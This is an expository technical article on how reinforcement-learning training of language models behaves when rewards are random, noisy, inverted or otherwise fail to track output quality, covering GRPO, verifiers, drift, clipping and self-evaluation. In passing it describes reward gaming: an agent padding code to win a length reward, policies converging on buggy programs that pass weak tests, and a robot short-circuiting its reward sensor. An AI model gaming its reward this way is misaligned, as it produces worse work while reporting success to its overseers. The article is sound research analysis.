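# Self-evaluation and improvement in reinforcement learning agents whose reward does not track quality

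## What it means for a reward not to track quality

In reinforcement learning, an agent produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Researchers have trained Go programs and walking robots this way, and the method is now a standard late stage in the training of language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this stage step by step.

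All of this assumes that the reward depends on how good the output was, but the two are often only loosely related. Test suites miss bugs and graders make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, mentions a carefully annotated mathematics dataset in which about 20% of the annotations were wrong. This raises the question of whether an agent can still improve its outputs from one attempt to the next when the reward is unrelated to their quality and, if it can, what causes the improvement.

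A *policy* is the agent's rule for producing outputs, which assigns a probability to each possible output. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from prompt to finished output and reward. *Output quality* is how good an output is by the standard that matters for the task, whether or not the reward measures it. A *verifier* checks an output and assigns the reward. It can be a test suite, an answer key or another model acting as judge. A *spurious reward* is one that has little, no or negative correlation with output quality.

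### One update, worked through

Suppose an agent writes short programs on request. At the start, 40% of its programs are good, meaning they do what the task asked, and the rest have bugs.

A raw reward is a poor guide to what the agent should do more of. If every program earns a 1, for example, the reward gives no reason to prefer any of them. Training algorithms therefore subtract a reference level called the *baseline*, usually the average reward for comparable outputs. The difference is called the *advantage*. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

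Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the second network and used the average of several outputs for the same prompt, and called the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one GRPO update into four steps: sample a group of outputs for one prompt, score each of them, normalize the scores within the group, and shift the policy towards the outputs that came out above average. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

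$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. (The full algorithm also caps how far one update can move the probability of each token, and penalizes drift away from a reference model.)

Suppose the agent writes four programs for one task. A and B are good, and C and D are bad. The table shows each program's reward and advantage under three verifiers. The coin column shows one possible outcome.

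| Program | Perfect verifier | Verifier that passes everything | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1, advantage +1 | 1, advantage 0 | 0, advantage −0.58 |
| B (good) | 1, advantage +1 | 1, advantage 0 | 0, advantage −0.58 |
| C (bad) | 0, advantage −1 | 1, advantage 0 | 1, advantage +1.73 |
| D (bad) | 0, advantage −1 | 1, advantage 0 | 0, advantage −0.58 |

Under the perfect verifier, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Under the verifier that passes everything, each reward equals the mean, so there is no update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A perfect verifier also produces no update when all four programs are good or all four are bad, which happens in about 16% of this agent's groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO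 that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output.

In this throw, the coin rewards a buggy program and penalizes both good ones. Each program's advantage averages zero across all sixteen possible throws, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for any group size. Individual throws still change the policy. For this agent, the typical size of an advantage is about 0.81 under the coin and 0.78 under the perfect verifier, so the coin changes the policy about as strongly as the verifier does, but in directions unrelated to quality.

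### The ways a reward can fail

A constant reward, such as the verifier that passes everything, produces no update. A random reward is a spurious reward drawn independently of the prompt and the output. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability regardless of the answer. When they set that probability to zero, the random reward became constant and the training signal vanished.

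A noisy reward can be wrong often and still carry information about quality. Suppose a verifier passes 80% of good programs and 30% of bad ones. If the example agent writes 100 programs, 40 of them good, the verifier passes 32 good programs and 18 bad ones, and makes 26 errors. Yet 64% of the programs that earn a reward are good, compared with 40% of all the programs the agent wrote. One measure of this is Youden's index J, the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted, which is 0.5 here.

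That arithmetic assumes the verifier's errors are independent across attempts, but real errors often repeat. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, alongside an extended suite with about 105 tests per task. A wrong program that passes three weak tests will pass them on every attempt, so it is rewarded every time. Zhang trained a small model on the original tests and looked at the groups in which at least one program passed. In 11.9% of them, every passing program failed the extended suite, so all the positive advantage in the group went to those programs. This figure somewhat overstates the damage, because an audit confirmed only a little under half of such rewarded programs as wrong; many of the others failed because of defects in the extended tests. Still, an overall accuracy figure can hide this kind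 of failure, since a verifier that is right on nine tasks in ten would be 90% accurate even if it accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones on the tenth, which trains the agent to write bugs on that task.

Sometimes the verifier measures a real property other than quality. Shao and colleagues tested a "format reward", which was given to any mathematics answer that put something inside the box for the final result, right or wrong. Other examples are a reward for long programs and a thumbs-up from a user who likes how the code looks. Such rewards can correlate with quality by accident. If longer programs happen to handle more edge cases, rewarding length favours good programs until the agent starts padding its code.

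Finally, a reward can be inverted. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines an inverted reward as one that gives 0 to correct answers and 1 to incorrect answers. It also uses a narrower version that rewards only one particular wrong answer, the one the model itself tends to give. In the program example, full inversion gives A and B an advantage of −1 and C and D an advantage of +1. A fully inverted reward contains as much information as a perfect one, and anybody who knew about the inversion could flip it back, but the agent cannot learn from the reward alone that it is inverted.

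### Where improvement could come from

If the agent improves under one of these rewards, the improvement could have come from three sources. One is information about quality that is still in the reward, as with the noisy verifier above.

The *model prior* is the probability the model assigns to each possible output before the training in question. Suppose that an agent writes the same good program for a task 40% of the time, and that its bad programs are split among twenty different bugs at 3% each. Anything that concentrates the policy on its most common output will then move it towards 100% good programs, even without information from the verifier. If a single bug instead accounts for 45% of the agent's programs, the same concentration will move it towards zero. This can happen in practice. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised one mathematics model's accuracy by 21.4 percentage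 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, and that spurious rewards mostly failed on models from other families.

The remaining candidate is an *internal evaluator*, which is any process inside the agent that ranks its outputs without outside feedback, such as confidence, agreement between samples, or explicit self-grading. In an early experiment, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had a version of OpenAI's Codex model write Python functions for 164 problems. A single attempt solved 37.7% of them. When the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, the figure rose to 44.5%. When they used the unit tests to choose, it was 77.5%. Selecting by the model's own confidence therefore gained about 7 of the 40 available percentage points. The result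 also depended on how confidence was calculated. In a related test, ranking programs by summed rather than average log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random.

Confidence computed from the model's probabilities is hard to distinguish from the prior, which comes from the same probabilities. Explicit self-grading, where the model reads a finished program and judges it, is at least a separate computation.

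### How to tell whether anything improved

With a bad verifier, training reward is nearly useless as evidence of program quality. A verifier that passes everything gives a perfect score from the first episode. A verifier that flips a coin gives an average reward of around 0.5 whatever the agent writes. If the verifier rewards length, the reward climbs steadily as the programs get longer.

Zhang measured how far the two can come apart by training copies of the same model on the same tasks, half of them with the original tests as reward and half with the extended suite. The copies on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On tasks outside the training set, with the extended suite scoring everyone, they finished 0.20 points *behind*, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Both sets of copies had improved a little over the starting model, so training did do something. But the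 extra 8.37 points corresponded to no measurable ability. (The models were small and the runs short, 400 steps, so this is no guarantee for larger ones.)

The measure that counts is therefore *held-out accuracy*, which is performance on tasks the agent did not train on, judged by a better standard than the training reward. Several runs with different random seeds are also needed. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, and under a coin-toss reward these include the reward itself, so one run may drift upwards and the next downwards. Zhang used five seeds per condition and treated each seed, rather than each program, as one observation. Five is still a small number, so even if all five paired runs agree, the p-value from Zhang's exact test cannot fall below 0.031.

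Accuracy itself comes in two versions. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which amounts to letting an oracle choose the best of the k. Researchers usually estimate it with a formula from Chen, Tworek and colleagues: draw n attempts at a task, count the c that are correct, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

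then average over tasks. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked from the n include no correct one.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can move in opposite directions. If the example agent has a 40% chance of success on every task, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@16 is practically 100%. Training might then make it more reliable but narrower, so that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 would rise to 50%, and its pass@16 would fall to 50%.

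### Three claims that people run together

"The agent improved" can mean that it produces good outputs more often, that it has gained new abilities, or that it has developed its own standard. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

Producing good outputs more often requires only a rise in held-out pass@1, which is the improvement reinforcement learning most reliably delivers, even with accurate rewards. *DeepSeekMath* reported that training improved the model's majority answer over many samples but not its pass@k, and interpreted this as bringing out correct answers already among the model's likely ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further and concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths of the trained models.

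The natural test for new abilities is pass@k at a large k, or success on tasks that the original model never solves. Clay and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can pass this test if the reward is detailed and accurate enough. On one competition mathematics problem, their model started at 3.9% correct and reached 10.2% with a reward for the final answer only, but 92.2% when a judge also gave credit for intermediate steps. This is arguably not a new ability, because at 3.9% per attempt the original model would have found the answer at least once in 128 tries about 99% of the time. When the experimenters first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, training with the detailed reward left it at 0%, although the model relearned some of the intermediate steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) provides a better case, reporting gains in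 both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. There, a teacher supplied guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, and reinforcement learning then consolidated what the teacher had introduced, so the new material came from outside the agent. A spurious reward provides neither accurate credit for partial steps nor a teacher's guidance.

Pass@1 and pass@k do not measure how an agent judges outputs, so they cannot show whether it has a standard of its own. To have one, the agent would have to rank its own outputs better than chance without outside feedback, act on the ranking, and keep doing so when the reward stops or favors the opposite ranking. Codex met the first condition weakly. It did not meet the second, because the researchers wrote the rule that picked the most confident program. A high success rate is not enough evidence either, because an agent trained on a perfect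 verifier could learn to write good programs every time and still have no standard. If the verifier were then inverted, that agent would go back to writing bad programs, as long as it still wrote an occasional bug.

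## Theory: what training does when the reward carries no information about quality

GRPO's update rule already settles a good part of the question. Write θ for the agent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a group of G outputs to a prompt x, the algorithm changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where η is the learning rate and the gradient term is the direction that makes output yᵢ more likely.

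A constant reward makes every advantage zero, so the policy gradient is zero too. Some training runs also penalize distance from a reference model. In those runs only the penalty can change the agent, and an agent that starts at the reference model stays there.

When a coin toss sets the reward, each output's advantage is zero on average, though it can be nonzero in any given group. This is true even if the coin is biased. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and every output has the same chance of reward, so the advantages all have the same expected value, which must be zero. The expected update is therefore zero, and to first order in η no output's expected probability changes.

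### A verifier slightly better than chance

Most real verifiers are neither perfect nor pure coins. Rad and colleagues turned the update rule into an equation that covers the whole range. Sort the outputs for one task into good and bad, and let p be the probability of a bad one. A single number z controls it, through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising z slightly raises the log-probability of a bad output at the rate 1 − p and lowers that of a good output at the rate p. If f(good) and f(bad) are the average advantages of the two kinds, the expected change in z per update is

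$$\eta\,[\,p\,f(\text{bad})(1-p) - (1-p)\,f(\text{good})\,p\,] = -\eta\,p(1-p)\,[f(\text{good})-f(\text{bad})]$$

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which contributes a second factor of p(1 − p).

The advantage gap depends on the verifier. Let TPR be the share of good outputs it accepts and FPR the share of bad ones, so that Youden's index is J = TPR − FPR. The verifier accepts a share q = TPR − Jp of all outputs, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage of a good output is (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ, and that of a bad one is (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ, which gives the equation of motion:

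$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with one update per unit of time. Every factor except J is positive as long as the agent produces both kinds of output, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Above zero, the bad share falls towards 0 from any starting mixture. Below zero, it climbs towards 1. At exactly zero, p stays where it is, whatever its value. (Training runs by Rad and colleagues on Python tasks followed this order.)

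In the first section's example, 40% of the agent's programs are good. With a poor verifier that accepts 70% of good programs and 60% of bad ones, J is 0.1, q is 0.64 and σ is 0.48, so the advantage gap is about 0.21. With a perfect verifier, J is 1, q is 0.4 and σ is 0.49, so the gap is about 2.04. The agent learns in the same direction from both, but roughly ten times more slowly from the poor one. These figures assume a group large enough for its average to match the true average. In groups of four, both gaps shrink by about a fifth, and their ratio hardly changes.

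The slowdown starts at tenfold and grows. Solving the equation for this agent shows that training with the poor verifier takes about 11 times as many updates as with a perfect one to reach 90% good programs, and about 25 times as many to reach 99%. When nearly all programs are good, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, so GRPO's division by σ magnifies the few differences that remain. But the poor verifier still rejects 30% of good programs, so its σ stays near 0.46. Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate", which is right about where training ends up but can understate how many updates it takes to get there.

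Training can also proceed at different speeds under verifiers with the same J. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 30% of good programs and no bad ones, while a lenient verifier accepts every good program and 70% of bad ones. J is 0.3 for both. When 40% of programs are good, the strict verifier has the larger gap, 0.92 against 0.78. When 95% are good, the lenient verifier has the larger gap, 2.47 against 0.66.

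A more serious limitation is that the equation gives every bad output the same chance of fooling the verifier. Rad and colleagues also showed that when several outputs earn the same reward, the agent reinforces the most common one most often because it samples that one most often. When J is positive, the policy ends up on whichever good output started with the highest probability. But a program with a bug that the tests never catch earns the same reward as a correct program. If 25% of the agent's outputs are such a program, 35% have bugs that the tests always catch, and the remaining 40% are split evenly between two correct programs, J starts at about 0.58. The program with the uncaught bug is still the most common one that passes, so under the equations the policy eventually converges on it. When the verifier repeats errors of this kind, the outcome depends on the model's initial output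 probabilities as well as on J.

If training penalizes the agent for moving away from the reference model, the bad share settles at an intermediate value, which is below the reference model's share if J is positive, above it if J is negative, and equal to it if J is zero. A strong penalty therefore limits both the harm from a misleading verifier and the improvement from a good one.

### Outputs the agent never produces

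At p = 1 the equation of motion gives no change, however good the verifier is. An agent that never writes a good program for a task never receives a reward for one, so the update has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier, where a policy's support is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has nearly the same effect. If a correct program has a probability of one in a million, an agent that makes 500 updates on the task with 16 samples each has a 0.8% chance of writing it even once. If it does, a coin-toss reward is as likely to penalize the program as to reinforce it. This is consistent with the experiment in which Clay and colleagues suppressed a correct answer to 0%, where it stayed even under a detailed and accurate reward.

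The barrier is strict only if each task has its own separate probabilities. In a neural network, an update on one task also changes the probabilities on others, so a program that never appeared for task A can become likely because a similar program earned a reward on task B.

### Why accuracy can still change

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a result about whole training runs instead of single updates. They assume that each reward is a coin toss independent of the prompt, the output and everything that has happened in training so far. Let R be the reward at some step, C the correctness of the output, X the prompt and H the training history. Then

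$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is close to restating what a random reward is. The more useful part of the theorem concerns the verifier that defines which outputs are correct. If nothing in training consults it, then replacing it with any other verifier leaves the probability distribution over training runs unchanged.

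The proof compares two imaginary runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts, sampling noise and coin tosses. One run has the true answer key, and the other has a key in which every answer is wrong. Neither sampling nor the reward depends on the key, so in the first step both agents produce the same outputs, receive the same rewards and make the same update. They therefore enter the second step as identical models. The same argument applies at every step, so the two runs finish with the same model.

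An agent trained this way would therefore have turned out the same if different answers had been correct. Its accuracy can still change, because accuracy compares the policy with the answer key and training changes the policy. Suppose an agent answers "yes" to a kind of question 60% of the time, and a run happens to raise this to 90%. Accuracy on those questions rises by 30 points if "yes" is correct and falls by 30 points if "no" is correct. Both outcomes are compatible with the theorem, which rules out only that the coin steered the agent toward the correct answer. If gains are more common than losses across many runs, the reason must be a connection between correctness and what the model already tends to do with the prompt. Such a connection is quite possible. As Mao and colleagues point out, a mathematical question with a unique answer already determines that answer, and a model may just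 be unable to work it out reliably.

Researchers can also accidentally leak information about the answer key into their results by picking the best of N finished runs by test score. This selection conveys up to log₂ N bits about the key, or up to three bits for eight runs. Even one bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one, so the average over all runs is better evidence of what random rewards do than the best run.

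The theorem also allows for training that changes the agent in a consistent direction. For example, a reward for the agent's own confidence is computed without the answer key, so the same proof applies, but the average update can be nonzero.

### Drift, shared parameters and step size

The expected update under a coin toss is zero, but an actual update almost never is. Mao and colleagues calculate its covariance, which describes how large the random steps are and in which directions they tend to go. For a fair coin it is

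$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g \mid \theta, x) = \frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x)$$

where ĝ is the update before multiplication by η, and F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the probabilities of the agent's outputs respond to each direction in parameter space. F depends on the model and the prompt but not on which outputs are correct. Larger groups make the steps smaller.

For the example agent and groups of four, a typical coin-toss update moves z by 0.23η in either direction. A perfect verifier moves it by 0.39η on average, always towards good programs. The difference grows with time because random steps partly cancel. If the agent's success rate stayed near 40%, 100 updates would typically move z by 2.3η with the coin and 39η with the perfect verifier. The verifier with J = 0.1 pushes z by only 0.039η per update, so its cumulative effect takes roughly 30 updates on the task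 to exceed the accumulated noise. A short run with a weak but informative verifier can therefore look the same as one with coin-toss rewards.

Rad and colleagues compare this movement to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is when no variant has an advantage. The fluctuations shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, because the agent then rarely produces both kinds of output in one group, so a policy that gets close to either extreme tends to stay there.

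Drift matters for a benchmark score because a language model uses the same parameters for every task. If each task had its own parameters, 500 tasks would drift independently, and their average would move about 22 times less than a single task does. Suppose the agent sometimes works through an example by hand before it writes code, and that this habit helps on most tasks. With shared parameters, a few chance rewards can make the habit more or less common everywhere, which raises or lowers accuracy on hundreds of tasks at once. The prompts influence which habits can be reinforced by chance in this way. Mao and colleagues trained a model on questions made of random tokens, and some runs improved substantially when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but not when the whole prompt was random.

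Finite step size adds a smaller effect. The expected change in z is zero, but p is a curved function of z, so equal steps up and down do not change p by equal amounts. Mao and colleagues give the general second-order term, which depends on the covariance and the curvature and can have either sign. For the example agent, this term changes the bad share by about −0.0013η² per update, so accuracy rises very slightly. The rise does not indicate a preference for quality, since an agent that started with 60% good programs would lose accuracy at the same rate. With η = 0.1, the effect of a perfect verifier is over 700 times larger.

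Curvature also affects entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards change expected entropy by an amount proportional to η², even without any other mechanism. For a policy with two possible outputs, entropy falls on average if the more common output has a probability below about 82%, and rises on average if the probability is higher. This is because any change to an evenly balanced policy makes it less balanced, while a very lopsided policy has more entropy to gain than to lose.

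### The dispute over clipping

The remaining candidate is GRPO's cap on changes in token probability. During an update, GRPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. If a token belongs to an output with a positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability disappears once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. A corresponding limit at 1 − ε applies to tokens that training is making less likely.

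Shao and colleagues proposed that the upper limit explains why random rewards can help. The limit lets a token with probability 0.5 rise to 0.6, a gain of 0.1, but lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012. A token above 0.83 can never reach the limit. Rewards that happen to favor a token would therefore raise likely tokens more than unlikely ones, and probability would gradually shift toward whatever the model already preferred. If the model's preferred answers were mostly correct, accuracy would rise. The hypothesis would also explain why only some models benefit.

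The limit has no effect on the first update after the agent samples a batch, because the old and new probabilities are still equal, so every ratio is 1. It matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch. In Rad and colleagues' equation, it contributes only terms of order η².

Chen and colleagues split GRPO's training objective into the part that would exist without clipping's upper limit and the correction that the limit introduces, then derive a bound on the correction's average size. With the settings of an actual run (a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, groups of 16, outputs of 4,096 tokens, and a limit that affects about one token in a thousand), the part without the limit is at least about 17 times larger than the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

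The bound alone does not quite establish this, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under a random reward, the uncapped part is large but cancels over time, while a correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would add up and overtake it after about 290 (17²) independent updates. The bound allows for a correction that large and consistent but does not show that one exists. The stronger evidence comes from training runs by Chen and colleagues, in which the same model often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on.

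They did find that clipping affects entropy. A policy has to raise the probability of unlikely tokens by large factors to spread its probability more widely, and the upper clipping limit prevents this. Entropy fell steadily in their random-reward runs with clipping and rose in those without it. Shao and colleagues also hold that clipping concentrates the policy on outputs it already favors, but the two groups disagree about whether this explains the gains. Concentration can help or hurt depending on the model prior, so lower entropy cannot serve as a learning signal by itself.

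Chen and colleagues base their explanation on how often random rewards go to the wrong outputs, rather than on clipping. Suppose n of the G outputs in a group are correct. They define the damage as the advantage a perfect verifier would have given the correct outputs minus the advantage the coin flip gives them, where advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The expected damage is n(G − n)/G, and its variance is a quarter of that. Both shrink as n rises from G/2 towards G, and a growing share of the damage then comes from correct outputs that miss their reward rather than wrong outputs that receive one. Chen and colleagues argue from this that stronger models are more likely to benefit.

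The formula explains why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it would rise. The expected damage equals the total advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the correct outputs, so a coin-flip reward gives them no advantage on average, whatever the model's accuracy. The formula is also symmetric, so in a group of 16 the expected damage is 1.75 whether 14 outputs are correct or only 2.

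### When any error is possible

All of these results concern particular algorithms and particular kinds of error. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked what any learning agent could achieve if the reward it observes may differ from the true reward in any way. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. (For the program-writing agent, a state would be a finished program, and the true reward its quality.) They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the true rewards from the start.

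The "no free lunch" theorem for corrupted rewards shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. The more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other, so it cannot do well in both.

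In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead. But as far as it can tell, the reward for cakes could just as well be the false one.

The exchange of worlds resembles the exchange of answer keys in the proof by Mao and colleagues. But unlike a coin-toss reward, which contains no information, a corrupted reward may contain a great deal that the agent does not know how to interpret, as with the inverted verifier in the first section. Because the theorem concerns guarantees, it does not prevent an agent that happens to hold the right assumptions about its verifier from doing very well, but the agent cannot have derived those assumptions from the reward alone.

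Mild restrictions on the corruption do not prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues considered environments in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, many states have high true rewards, and at most a few states are corrupt. An agent that knows all of this and uses Bayesian reasoning to maximize the *true* reward can still settle permanently on the worst state when just two states are corrupt, because its observations fit equally well with a world in which that state is the best. If ten states may be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

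An agent benefits from being able to learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Take two states with observed rewards of 0 and 1, at most one of which is corrupt. An agent that sees only the reward of the state it is in can rule out just one of the four possible combinations of true rewards. If it can observe both rewards from both states, and the observations agree, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other combination would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state that is known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If two states may be corrupt, observations from five states are enough, since at least three of them must be right. The extra observations could come from an expert's actions,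 stories that convey human values, or an occasional careful evaluation by a person.

This solution assumes that errors depend on where the agent observes from, as they do with a faulty sensor. A reviewer who misunderstands a certain kind of program will misjudge it from every viewpoint, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors need a different analysis. Without any limit on corruption, the impossibility result applies again, because no agent can distinguish a world without errors from one in which all observations are wrong in the same way.

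An agent's own judgement of its programs could act as another viewpoint in this sense. How much it adds depends on whether its errors differ from the verifier's. If the agent overlooks the same bug as the tests, its judgement only adds support for the faulty program.

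## Theory: what an agent's own judgement can add

An agent's opinion of its own program comes from the same parameters that wrote the program, so it is not obvious how that opinion could help. A basic theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, seems to rule it out. If some data X carry information about a quantity W, and Y is anything computed from X alone, then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

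A trained model's grade of its own work is computed from the model and its prompts, so it cannot contain more information about the answer key than they already do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the puzzle of how a model can then improve itself. They answer that a model can contain "hidden knowledge" that it has trouble accessing, and that self-improvement extracts this knowledge without creating any.

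The inequality applies to the total information in the data, regardless of how hard it is to extract. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which destroys no information but makes a text unusable to a reader without the key. Decrypting the text makes it usable again. *Usable information* therefore depends on the reader. It measures how much better a given family of predictors can guess the answer with the data than without them, and unlike ordinary mutual information, it can increase through computation.

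*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces the puzzle to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and found ideas that were new to human players, although the rules of chess already implied them. (AlphaZero did not rely only on its own judgement, because the rules also determined who won each game.) Mao and colleagues argue that training can similarly make it easier for a model to work out an answer that the question already determines.

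### The generation-verification gap

Suppose the example agent, whose programs are good 40% of the time, writes two drafts and keeps the one it prefers. Both drafts are good 16% of the time and both are bad 36% of the time, so the choice matters only in the other 48% of cases, when one is good and one is bad. If the agent picks the good draft in 70% of these cases, 16% + 0.7 × 48% = 49.6% of the kept drafts are good. If it picks at random, the figure stays at 40%, and if it picks correctly only 30% of the time, the figure falls to 30.4%.

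In general, let g be the share of good drafts and a the chance of a correct pick when the drafts differ. The share of good drafts among those kept is

$$g' = g^2 + 2g(1-g)a = g + g(1-g)(2a-1)$$

The factor 2a − 1 equals Youden's index, J, if the agent passes or fails each draft separately, with independent errors, and picks at random when both drafts get the same verdict. An agent that picks correctly 70% of the time is as good a judge as a verifier with J = 0.4. As with a verifier, quality improves if the factor is positive and declines if it is negative.

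Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* for any such procedure. Write Q(f) for the average quality of a model f's outputs, and let s(x, y) be the score the model gives its own output y. Multiply each output's probability by a weight w(s) that depends on the score, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If f_w is the resulting distribution, then

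$$\text{gap}(f) = Q(f_w) - Q(f)$$

A filter that discards every output below a threshold gives each output a weight w of 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model uses w = exp(s/β). In the two-draft example, the gap is 9.6 percentage points.

For the gap to improve the agent, its outputs have to vary in quality, since g(1 − g) is zero when all drafts are good or all are bad. The scores have to favour the better ones. And training has to reproduce the reweighted distribution, which is how the gain reaches later episodes. In the example, the kept drafts become training text and *fine-tuning* adjusts the agent to make that text more probable. An agent that fitted the text perfectly would write good programs as often as they occur in it, so 49.6% of its single drafts would now be good, with no selection at all. Song and colleagues allow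 for imperfect fitting. If the quality of the trained model differs from that of the reweighted distribution by at most ε, then

$$Q(f_{\text{new}}) - Q(f) \ge \text{gap}(f) - \varepsilon$$

The new agent can write two drafts again and pick one, and the process can repeat. If its picks stay 70% accurate, the share of single drafts that are good rises each round, from 40% to 50%, 60%, 69% and then 78%. If its picks stay 30% accurate, the share falls from 40% to 30%, 22% and then 15%.

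That accuracy is unlikely to last, because bad drafts that survive a round of selection tend to be the ones the agent misjudges. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Accuracy after training can also overstate self-improvement. Two of their models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for, because fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format.

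A model might judge better than it writes because, for some tasks, checking a solution takes far less computation than finding one. Sudoku is a standard example, yet most of the models that Song and colleagues tested on small Sudoku puzzles gained almost nothing by filtering their own attempts. One with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided and gained 17 points from filtering, while smaller models of the same family barely improved. Apparently the check has to be easy for the model in question, not just in principle. On trivia questions, every model in that family gained less than one point, even one that answered 41% correctly. This fits the distinction between present and usable information, because a trivia question does not determine its answer. A model that never learned the fact has nothing to compute it from, and gets little help from looking at its own guess.

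### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as *sharpening*, which means shifting a model's probability towards the outputs that it scores highest itself. The score could be a grade from the model acting as judge. For their theorems they use a simpler one, the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole output:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

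A language model can fail to find its own most likely output because it writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token need not begin the most likely program. Suppose the agent starts with a loop 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two ways of finishing, while the other 40% of the time it starts with a recursive function and always finishes in the same way. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one of the loop programs, each of which has a probability of 30%, even though the recursive program has a probability of 40%. Long outputs have many more branches, and Huang and colleagues show that finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case (no efficient general method is known for such problems). Computing the probability of an output that is already written is easy. Training only has to raise a single output's probability above one half, because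 choosing the most likely token at each step is then guaranteed to find it.

They analyze two ways of training towards the likeliest output. In the first, the model writes N outputs per prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes on it. The guarantee requires that the model being trained can represent the distribution of kept outputs, and that the likeliest outputs turn up often enough in sampling. They measure the second requirement by a coverage coefficient,

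$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y*(x) is the likeliest output for prompt x. If that output has a probability of 0.4 on every prompt, C is 2.5. If it has 0.4 on 99 prompts out of a hundred and one in a million on the last, C is about 10,000, so a few hard prompts can dominate the cost. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound to match. For any method that only samples outputs and reads off their probabilities, with the same number of samples for every prompt, the worst-case number of samples grows at least in proportion to C, apart from a logarithmic factor. Adapting the number of samples to the prompt reduces the cost of reaching a high level of reliability.

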